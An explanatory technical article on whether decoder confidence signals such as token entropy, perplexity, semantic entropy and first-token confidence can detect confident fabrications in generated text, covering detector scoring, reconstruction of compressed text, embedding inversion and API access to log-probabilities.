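# Entropy and decoder confidence as detectors of confident fabrication in generated text

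## What decoder confidence is and how a detector is scored

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots work this way, and so do many systems for summarising, translating and transcribing. Their output is nearly always fluent but sometimes false, as when it includes an invented date, a misread figure or a claim that appears nowhere in the source document. Researchers call such content hallucination, though some studies count only statements that are false about the world and others count anything the supplied source does not support.

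Checking each output against a trustworthy reference is slow, and often no reference exists, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the generation process. Before writing each word, the model computes a probability for every word it could write next. A low probability, or probability spread over many candidates, might mark text that deserves a check. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) give the usual rationale in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*: when the training data covers material well, only a few continuations are plausible, and when that support weakens, the probabilities spread out. Many errors fit this pattern, but it may not hold for the most dangerous ones, where a fluent sentence is correct except for one name, digit or "not" that the model wrote as confidently as the words around it.

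### From token probabilities to one score

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At step $t$, the model takes in the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. A decoding rule then selects the next token, $y_t$. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The token probability of $y_t$ is $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$.

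Token entropy describes the whole distribution at that step, including all the tokens that the model did not write:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy is zero when one token holds all the probability. It is $\log k$ when $k$ tokens share the probability equally, so 1.5 nats corresponds to an even choice among four or five tokens. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". With probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold", the entropy at the gap is about 0.90 nats.

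Entropy is usually high when token probability is low, but not always, because entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the model's whole distribution. Suppose one token has probability 0.98 and another 0.02, and sampling draws the second. The entropy is only 0.10 nats, but $-\log p$ for the sampled token is 3.9, so a detector that uses token probability catches it and one that uses only entropy doesn't. This cannot happen under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

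Judging a sentence takes one number, and generation produces dozens. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, but that product shrinks with length: 40 tokens at 0.98 each come to 0.45, and 400 come to 0.0003. Most methods average the logarithms instead. The mean log-probability of an output of $T$ tokens is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

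and its perplexity is $\exp(-\bar{\ell})$. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) glosses perplexity as how "surprised" the model is by its own token choice. An output whose tokens all had probability 0.98 has a perplexity of 1.02; at 0.5 apiece it is 2. Exponentiation preserves order, so perplexity and mean log-probability sort any set of outputs the same way, and as detectors they are one and the same.

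Averaging the $H_t$ gives the mean token entropy. The alternative to averaging is to keep only the most suspicious token in the output:

$$p_{\min} = \min_t \, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad H_{\max} = \max_t \, H_t$$

*HD-NDEs* (2025) tests all four combinations, the maximum and the average of both $-\log p$ and entropy.

Papers name these measures inconsistently, so comparisons between them should rely on the formulas. *HD-NDEs* uses "MaxProb" for the largest $-\log p$, which belongs to the *least* probable token. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) calls that same token's probability "Min-P". *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) defines maximum token probability as the highest probability of any token in the answer, which a single predictable comma can push close to 1.

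"Length-normalised entropy" can refer to two different quantities. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, it is the average negative log-likelihood over several sampled answers. When those samples are missing, the code instead uses the mean negative log-probability of the single answer, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Villani and colleagues list perplexity and length-normalised entropy as separate methods, but for the two models they show in detail, the detection scores agree to three decimals on all eight datasets, so the two rows probably measure the same quantity.

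Decoder confidence is any score computed from the model's token probabilities as it generates text. It differs from stated confidence, which is the confidence an answer expresses in its wording. Pesaranghader and Li describe eliciting stated confidence with a second prompt that requests a number from 0 to 1. In their example, the model answers "Yes, it does" to a question about Canadian interest rates and gives a confidence of 0.65. That number is also generated text, with its own token probabilities, and it need not match the probabilities behind the "Yes". A model can write "I am not sure" with near-certainty at every token, or write "definitely" when "probably" was almost as likely.

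### Errors that keep the wording

A meaning-changing output scores as very similar to its source or reference but asserts something different. Here are three invented cases:

- **Name.** The source has "The board appointed Karin Lindqvist on Monday", and the output has "Karin Lundqvist".
- **Number.** The source has "Give 15 mg twice a day", and the output has "50 mg".
- **Negation.** The source has "The scan showed no fracture", and the output has "The scan showed a fracture".

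Each output differs from its source in a single word or figure. A similarity measure based on shared words rates all three pairs as close matches, and a hurried reader may well miss the difference too.

A confident fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that the model generated with high decoder confidence. The 50 mg sentence is one if the model gave "50" a probability of 0.98. If the probability was 0.3, the sentence is just as wrong and as similar to its source, but a confidence score has a fair chance of catching it. Confident fabrications also occur without a source, as when a model makes up a birthplace for an obscure person. The hardest errors to detect are confident fabrications that closely resemble a source, because neither a similarity check nor a confidence check flags them.

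### One wrong number in forty tokens

The probability of the wrong token matters a lot. Suppose we put a wrong number in a 40-token sentence where each token has an entropy of 0.10 nats.

| The sentence | Mean entropy (nats) | Maximum entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 tokens correct | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| One wrong number, entropy 1.5 | 0.135 | 1.50 |
| One wrong number, generated at probability 0.98 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

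In the second row, the model was unsure of the number. The 40 entropies add up to 39 × 0.10 + 1.5 = 5.4 nats, so their mean is 0.135. The maximum rises fifteenfold, but the mean rises by only 0.035, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between sentences. In a 400-token answer, the same error would raise the mean only to 0.1035.

In the third row the model gave the wrong number a probability of 0.98 and the remaining 0.02 to one alternative. The entropy at that position is

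$$-(0.98 \log 0.98 + 0.02 \log 0.02) \approx 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098$$

which is what the correct tokens around it have. Neither the mean nor the maximum shows anything. Token probability does no better, because 0.98 is an unremarkable value. No cleverer way of combining the 40 numbers would help either: the error has left no trace in them. Villani and colleagues state the general limit. If the entropies of wrong outputs follow the same distribution as those of correct outputs, no test on entropies has any power, and they name a model trained on incorrect data as a case where this happens.

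The maximum seems best suited to errors that the model was unsure of, but entropy also rises for many reasons unrelated to error. If "cut" and "hold" in the Bank of Canada example were "increase" and "lift", with the probabilities still at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy would still be 0.90 nats, but the sentence would mean the same whichever word the model wrote. The first word of a sentence and the order of items in a list produce the same kind of harmless spread. The formula uses only probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice between opposite forecasts. Semantic entropy, the spread over the meanings of several sampled answers, is an attempt to make this distinction.

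If each token has a 1% chance of being one of these harmless forks, independently of the others, a 40-token sentence has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a 400-token answer has a 98% chance. A detector that uses the maximum token entropy would therefore flag nearly every long answer, while one that uses the mean would miss a real warning because the other tokens would dilute it.

Villani and colleagues try to get the benefit of both. They collect token entropies from outputs already labelled correct and define $\hat{F}_0(z)$ as the share of those entropies at or below $z$. Their Calibrated Entropy Score is

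$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{H}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(H_{\max})}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the mean token entropy of the new output. A score near 1 means that both the average and the peak are high by the standards of correct text. The sentence in the third row of the table gets the same score as the correct sentence.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each output a risk score and flags the output if the score is above a threshold. Recall is the share of erroneous outputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are erroneous. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate.

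Precision depends on something outside the detector, namely how common errors are. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs with an error, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1% of 10,000 outputs contain an error, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 70 of the 100 erroneous outputs and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Its precision is 70 / 1,060, or about 6.6%. A reviewer would open about fifteen flagged outputs for each real error found, and 30 errors would go unflagged. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.7%.

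Research datasets rarely have an error rate like that. In the 80 combinations of model and dataset that Villani and colleagues tested, the median hallucination rate was 27%, ranging from 4% to 78%. At 27%, the same detector from the last paragraph has a precision of 72%. A precision figure from a benchmark therefore applies in practice only if errors are about as common there as in the benchmark.

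Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that the detector ranks a random erroneous output as riskier than a random correct one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. Suppose two erroneous outputs have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three correct ones have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The erroneous output scores higher in five of the six pairs of one erroneous and one correct output, so the AUROC is 0.83.

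AUROC needs no threshold and does not change with the error rate, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But because it ignores the error rate, a detector with a good AUROC can still have low precision when errors are rare. AUROC also averages over all the errors in the test set, so a good score can hide poor detection of confident fabrications. Suppose four fifths of the errors come with visible uncertainty and the detector ranks them with an AUROC of 0.85, while the remaining fifth are confident and it ranks them at chance. The overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78, even though the detector is useless on the confident errors. The actual AUROC for confident errors may even be below 0.5, because the detector ranks an error as safer than the typical correct answer if the model was more confident in it.

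Measured AUROCs for these signals are often lower than 0.78. Villani and colleagues had each model answer 500 questions per dataset and used GPT-4.1-nano to label the answers. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.60 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. On those two models, the Calibrated Entropy Score beat perplexity in ten of sixteen comparisons, never by more than 0.021, which is within the standard deviations they report. They built $\hat{F}_0$ from the same answers they scored, so the Calibrated Entropy Score's small lead may not hold on new data. Adding the maximum to the mean seems to help a little at best.

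A detector's score also depends on the unit being scored. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) scores individual tokens, on the hypothesis that a wrong token's position in the wrong passage affects how easy it is to detect. It computes AUROC both over the whole dataset and within each response. A detector that is good at finding the worst spot in an answer can still be poor at deciding which answers need checking, so token-level and answer-level figures should not be ranked together.

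### Who can read the probabilities

Mean log-probability, perplexity and minimum token probability require only the probability of each token in the text, while token entropy requires the distribution over all possible next tokens. One pass through the model yields both. Many interfaces return only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Villani and colleagues accept this as a substitute, but an entropy computed over $k$ tokens cannot exceed $\log k$, which is 1.6 nats for five tokens and 3.0 for twenty. Stated confidence requires only the generated text, and semantic entropy requires only the text of several generations. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, requires access to those activations.

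Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, has access to all of this. Customers of the large commercial providers have access to much less, and often to nothing for the newest models.

OpenAI's API reference still lists an option, `message.output_text.logprobs`, that returns log-probabilities with the answer. But according to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's migration guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove every log-probability setting unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which switches off the hidden reasoning before the answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so under that rule they return no log-probabilities. The same should hold for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, because both reject requests with effort "none", according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, though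 OpenAI does not mention log-probabilities there.

Even a model that supports log-probabilities may not return enough alternative tokens to compute entropy. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of that older model could get the log-probability of each written token, which is enough to compute perplexity, but got a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives.

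Google expanded access to log-probabilities and then reduced it. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. The evidence on later models comes from Google's developer forum, which is a weaker source than reference documentation. One user, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, posted an error message indicating that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews do not support the feature. Another, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that it worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer Interactions interface has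 no field for log-probabilities.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software library. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation lists both log-probability fields as "ignored", so a request that includes them succeeds but returns no probabilities. The page covers only this compatibility layer, and Anthropic recommends its native interface for full use of its models.

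Pesaranghader and Li suggest two ways around a closed interface. A developer can generate the answer many times and count how often each next token appears, which multiplies the compute required, or run the finished text through a separate open-weight model and take the entropy from there. The second method takes little compute, but it measures the second model's uncertainty, and either model may contain information that the other lacks. Closed interfaces already affect research. The commercial models that Villani and colleagues tested are GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini, all several generations behind the models that OpenAI now sells.

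## Text rebuilt from a shortened copy

In a reconstruction task, a model restores a text that has been deliberately damaged. The original is the exact right answer, so comparing the model's output with it reveals every changed name, number or negation. This makes errors that change the meaning easier to count than in open-ended writing.

Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, study reconstruction as a way of saving space. They delete part of a text, store what is left (the skeleton), and later have a language model rebuild the full text from the skeleton alone. One intended use is the memory of an AI agent, which may have to store long conversation histories in limited space. Their main experiments use BBC News articles and retention rates (the share of characters kept) from 0.9 down to 0.1. They prompt Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to restore only what is missing,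 without paraphrasing or adding meaning.

The deletion rule determines what the model has to reconstruct. WordFreq sorts words into three classes by how common they are in English and deletes whole words at random from each class, in proportion to the class's share of the text. It keeps numerals and punctuation. LP, named after linear programming, uses six classes and deletes first from those whose loss should lower the similarity score least. WordLen removes spaces, then vowels (so "documentation" becomes "dcmnttn"), then short words. Step removes characters at regular intervals, regardless of word boundaries.

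### Four scores for the same text

Zou and colleagues rely mainly on BERTScore, a similarity measure that can give credit for a paraphrase. A small language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that reflects the token and its context. If the original has vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the rebuilt text has $b_1, \dots, b_n$, then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

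Each token gets credit for its closest counterpart in the other text, and the score averages those credits.

ROUGE-L measures only how similar the wording of two texts is. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. "The scan showed no fracture" and "The scan showed a fracture" share four of their five words, so their score is 0.8.

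The other two measures use software that finds named entities, such as people and places. Entity recall is the share of the original's entity mentions that appear in the rebuilt text. The unsupported-entity rate is the share of entities in the rebuilt text that have no match in the original.

At half retention, the four measures give different pictures of the same outputs:

| Deletion rule | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Entity recall | Unsupported entities |
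|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordFreq | 0.931 | 0.664 | 0.722 | 13.3% |
| LP | 0.948 | 0.748 | 0.653 | 14.5% |
| WordLen | 0.948 | 0.714 | 0.760 | 17.1% |
| Step | 0.83 | 0.149 | 0.088 | 78.7% |

LP beats WordFreq on BERTScore by 0.017, far more than the sampling error of about 0.003, but it loses 35% of the entity mentions, while WordFreq loses 28%. LP loses more because it makes its deletions where they should lower BERTScore the least, and nothing in that calculation protects names. WordLen matches LP on BERTScore but recovers 11 percentage points more of the entities.

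In the most extreme case, Step, the rebuilt articles contain fewer than one in ten of the original entity mentions but still have a BERTScore of 0.83. According to Zou and colleagues, any prose in the right genre scores above 0.8 whatever it asserts, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. Between WordFreq's mildest and harshest deletion, BERTScore falls only from 0.984 to 0.853, while entity recall falls from 0.937 to 0.268.

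The original articles average about 40 entity mentions each. At WordFreq's rates, a rebuilt article would have roughly four entities that match nothing in the original.

### Changed facts in fluent sentences

One of the rebuilt BBC texts has "general Kennedy" where the original had "general election". It comes from a six-class version of WordFreq at half retention. A reader with only the rebuilt text might think Kennedy was an army officer.

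Another example starts from a sentence about the film *Romancing the Stone*, for which Kathleen Turner won a Golden Globe in 1985. After heavy deletion, the skeleton reads "Swash adventure Rom Douglas's Kathleen 1985." The model turned this into a sentence saying the film "was released in 1985", and the result has a BERTScore of 0.926. The film came out in 1984. An entity check would miss this error too, because 1985 appears in both texts, attached to different events.

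Negations are not named entities, but they are just as vulnerable to wrong guesses. In a third example, the original reports that a party's sums "do not add up". The deletion rule removed the "not", so the skeleton has "the sums do add". The model correctly restored the "not", but it was relying on what politicians usually say about their opponents' sums. If the original had been a rare case of praise, the same guess would have reversed its meaning.

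Zou and colleagues had four people, including three of the study's authors, compare 54 rebuilt texts with their originals to measure how often facts change. The annotators did not know which deletion rule or retention rate had produced each text. They labelled three to five facts per text as preserved, distorted or missing, for a total of 1,062 judgments.

| Retention | Rule | Preserved | Distorted | Missing |
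|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | WordFreq, six classes | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.5 | LP | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.3 | WordFreq, six classes | 16% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.3 | LP | 26% | 43% | 32% |
| 0.1 | WordFreq, six classes | 1% | 12% | 88% |
| 0.1 | LP | 5% | 24% | 71% |

The "distorted" column matters most for meaning-changing errors. At a retention rate of 0.5, about a third of the facts are present but wrong. At 0.1, most facts have disappeared, which is less deceptive. The annotators confirmed pure invention in only 4 of the 54 texts, three of them at the lowest retention rate, so most unsupported entities are distorted versions of real ones.

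These percentages are rough because each row is based on only about nine texts. Annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 to 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly disagreed about whether a fact was distorted or missing, so the split between those two columns is less certain than the "preserved" column.

Zou and colleagues then gave the same task to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each judging about 25,000 facts across all the main deletion rules. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and each agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves. For three-class WordFreq at half retention, Claude judged 56% of facts preserved and found an invented claim in 10% of texts.

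The results at mild deletion may matter more in practice. At 0.9 retention, WordFreq's BERTScore was 0.984 and the text looked almost unchanged, but the two models classified 7% and 9% of the facts as distorted or missing. At 0.7 retention, the BERTScore was 0.965 and the figures were 20% and 26%.

### Why similarity scores miss a changed fact

BERTScore has the same weakness as mean token entropy because it also averages over the whole text. Suppose a 40-token sentence has one wrong number, whose closest match has a cosine similarity of 0.8, and every other token matches perfectly. The sentence scores 0.995. A second version that gets the number right but harmlessly rewords five tokens, each with a cosine similarity of 0.9, scores 0.988, lower than the version with the error.

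A cosine as high as 0.8 for a wrong number is plausible because these vectors come from models that learn from context. "15 mg" and "50 mg" appear in the same kinds of sentence, as do the names of rival politicians and neighbouring towns. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) illustrates the same problem for negation with the Czech for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", which differ by a two-letter prefix. The paper presents the pair as an example of sentences expected to score as highly similar, but gives no score for it.

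*MedMeta* (2026) used BERTScore to compare medical conclusions written by language models with a reference. The models wrote conclusions from real study findings and from negated versions of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.855 with the real evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence, a gap no larger than the standard error. For the other five model setups, conclusions from negated evidence scored as high as those from real evidence or slightly higher.

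BERTScore handles changed numbers somewhat better. *FinNuE* (2025) tests it on financial sentences that differ only in their figures. In the simplest setting, BERTScore ranked the numerically closest variant above the farthest in about 92% of cases, so its scores partly reflect the size of a number. But the same numerical change lowers the score by a different amount in "revenue rose 50%" than in "margins reached 15%", so no single cut-off can separate right figures from wrong ones. This also affects studies that use a similarity threshold to decide which answers are correct, because answers with changed facts can pass the threshold.

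### When the original is gone

The annotators found the distorted facts by comparing two texts. A user of the stored memory can't do that, because the system keeps only the skeleton of the original. The rebuilt text also doesn't look damaged. A corrupted file might have gaps or garbled characters, but a language model fills in a grammatical word of the expected kind, such as another surname or date. Zou and colleagues warn that the result "still reads as a record", which is dangerous if someone later treats it as an account of what a user agreed to.

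They advise deleting only mildly, storing names, quantities and commitments word for word next to the skeleton, and labeling rebuilt text as rebuilt. For legal, medical and financial documents, they recommend lossless storage.

### Text recovered from embeddings

The same error appears when a model rebuilds text from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Search systems store embeddings to find related documents quickly. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) set out to show that someone who stole the embeddings could recover the text. Their method, Vec2Text, writes a first guess, computes its embedding, and revises the guess to bring that embedding closer to the stolen one. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds.

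Vec2Text was tested on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with fake names that other researchers had inserted in place of the real ones. The recovered notes had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the originals, close to the maximum of 1, but only 26% matched exactly. Vec2Text got the full name right 89% of the time. In one note, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson".

An exact match is a strict test, and some of the other 74% surely differ only in punctuation or word order. A worked example shows that cosine similarity does little to distinguish these harmless cases from the harmful ones. The original is about Nabo Gass, an artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The second guess has him born on 18 August in "Egeland", while the third has the right date and town and lacks only a comma. Both guesses have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

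Morris and colleagues found a strong correlation between cosine similarity and BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, across 1,000 recovered texts. This is good evidence that a high cosine similarity means similar wording, but weak evidence that the facts are right, since changing a single name hardly affects either score. Vec2Text also selects its guesses by cosine similarity, so a high final value partly reflects that selection.

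In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to newer commercial embeddings, using passages of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, and the average BERTScore was 97.9 out of 100. For Wikipedia passages, the figures were 14.4% and 90.7. The health-related texts are questions and requests that people typed to a chatbot, which are more formulaic than hospital notes, so the rise from 26% to 47.4% doesn't measure progress.

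Elaasar and Lopes did not measure whether names and numbers survived, so the share of inexact recoveries that change the meaning is unknown. In one of their example pairs, a question about the "early warning signs" of type 2 diabetes in adults becomes a question about its symptoms and treatment. They caution that some of the pairs they display can't have come from the test set, so this one illustrates a possible error but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

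### Testing decoder confidence on rebuilt text

None of these three studies reports the probabilities the rebuilding model gave to its own words. Zou and colleagues compute token probabilities with GPT-2, a small older model, but only to choose which words to delete from the original. Both Vec2Text studies use greedy decoding and publish no token probabilities. The three studies therefore leave untested whether decoder confidence would catch errors like "general Kennedy".

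Zou and colleagues left perplexity out of their evaluation, arguing that it measures fluency and would give good scores to the errors they were looking for. That is a reasonable objection to perplexity from a separate language model that sees only the finished text, but the rebuilding model's own probabilities also depend on the skeleton. If the skeleton has a gap where a surname should be, the model may spread its probability over many surnames, and a low probability for the one it writes would then be a useful warning.

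Other errors would probably leave no such trace. Deletion can push together two words that were far apart in the original, and the model may then copy both with near-certainty. The model may also fill a gap with something it knows well. In the *Romancing the Stone* example, it added the first name "Michael" to "Douglas", which was correct but came from outside the sentence. It could add a well-known fact with the same confidence even if that fact were wrong for the text in question.

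The materials for a test already exist. Zou and colleagues released the original texts, the skeletons and the rebuilt outputs. They also used an open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for some of the rebuilding. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.960 on BERTScore at half retention with LP deletion, against 0.948 for Gemini, so it is a realistic decoder. The test would have four steps:

1. Run the Llama model on the released skeletons and save the probability and entropy of every token. Gemini's existing outputs won't do, because Google has retired that version and a second model's probabilities would measure the second model's uncertainty.
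2. Have annotators compare each new text with its original and mark the exact words that distort a fact. The existing fact lists can be reused, since they come from the originals alone, but the existing verdicts apply to Gemini's texts. With 100 articles, about four facts each and a distortion rate near 30%, half retention would yield about 120 labelled positives.
3. Separate the entities that the model copied from the skeleton from those it had to fill in. At half retention, the WordFreq skeleton still contains 62% of the entity mentions. A detector could earn a good AUROC merely by telling copied words from guessed ones, and a simple search of the skeleton does that without any probabilities.
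4. Among the filled-in entities, compute the AUROC of minimum token probability and maximum entropy for wrong against right ones, and count the wrong ones that the model wrote with a probability above, say, 0.9.

Gemini correctly restored about 32% of the entities that WordFreq had deleted, so the last step should have plenty of both right and wrong guesses to compare. The count of wrong entities above 0.9 would directly measure confident fabrication. Distortions made entirely of copied words, like the misplaced 1985, need a separate count, because searching the skeleton can't find them and the model's confidence in each copied word may well be high.

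## Short factual questions

Researchers have tested decoder confidence extensively on short factual questions, but nobody has yet tested it on rebuilt text. A typical question is "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?", with "Portugal" as the reference answer. The model answers from memory, and a judge, usually another language model, compares the answer with the reference, so researchers can easily collect thousands of labels. The setting also suits confidence signals because a short answer usually contains only one claim, with few other words to mask low confidence in it.

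### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy is meant to count uncertainty over the meaning of an answer and ignore uncertainty over its wording. The main study of it is by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which concerns a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated protein, but a model may answer G12C on one attempt and G12D on the next. The method has three steps:

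1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question ten times. Each token is a random draw from the model's own probabilities, after the least likely tokens have been cut off.
2. **Group.** A second model, GPT-3.5, judges whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. The judge also sees the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing without it.
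3. **Compute the entropy.** Each group $c$ gets a share $P(c)$ of the total probability, and semantic entropy is the spread across groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\log P(c), \qquad P(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} \tilde{p}(s)}{\sum_{s} \tilde{p}(s)}$$

Here $\tilde{p}(s)$ is the probability of a sampled answer $s$, adjusted for length by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the interface returns no probabilities, another version sets $P(c)$ to the fraction of the ten answers in group $c$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well.

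Suppose the ten answers to the sotorasib question come in five different wordings, which occur three, two, one, two and two times. The discrete version then gives these results in three invented cases:

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Six G12C, four G12D | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| Ten G12C | 1.56 | 0 |
| Ten G12D | 1.56 | 0 |

Entropy over wordings is the same in all three cases. Semantic entropy separates the first case, where the model is unsure of the fact, from the second, where it is unsure only of the phrasing. But semantic entropy gives the third case, where all ten answers are wrong, the same score as the second.

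Farquhar and colleagues exclude this third case by definition. They aim to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could have changed them. This leaves out errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data was wrong, false answers it learned to give because training rewarded them, and systematic failures of reasoning.

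The grouping step can also go wrong. When LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the judge put these into separate groups, and the method flagged a correct answer. The opposite mistake would be worse for detecting confident fabrication. If the judge treated "Lindqvist" and "Lundqvist" as equivalent, the score would not reflect the disagreement between the samples.

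### Results across thirty tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school arithmetic. The prompt asked for a complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. The model also answered each question once at a low temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and GPT-4 marked that answer right or wrong.

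Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Naive entropy, which is computed from the sampled answers without grouping them, averaged 0.691, so grouping by meaning added about 0.10. P(True) averaged 0.698. This method shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the main answer is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the score. A probe trained on the model's final activations averaged 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

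These figures count every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method is not designed to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors. They also argue that arbitrary errors must be a large share of the total, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle detect other kinds too. That argument depends on how good the probe was, and they trained theirs on only 400 questions per dataset. In the tests by Villani and colleagues, a similar probe beat the Calibrated Entropy Score in 56% of experiments, and that score beat semantic entropy in 72%.

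Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answer. Farquhar and colleagues also made errors more likely by withholding these passages, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

### Confidence in the first token

Sampling ten answers and comparing their meanings is expensive. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether a single answer contains most of the same information. They use greedy decoding and look only at the first token with content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities $\tilde{p}_i$ to sum to 1, and compute

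$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} \tilde{p}_i \log \tilde{p}_i$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Most of the interesting cases score near 1. For example, an even split between two tokens scores 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The main comparison is with agreement in meaning, which is the share of ten additional answers from the model that mean the same as its greedy answer.

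| Dataset | Model | Correct answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement in meaning | AUROC, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
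| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |

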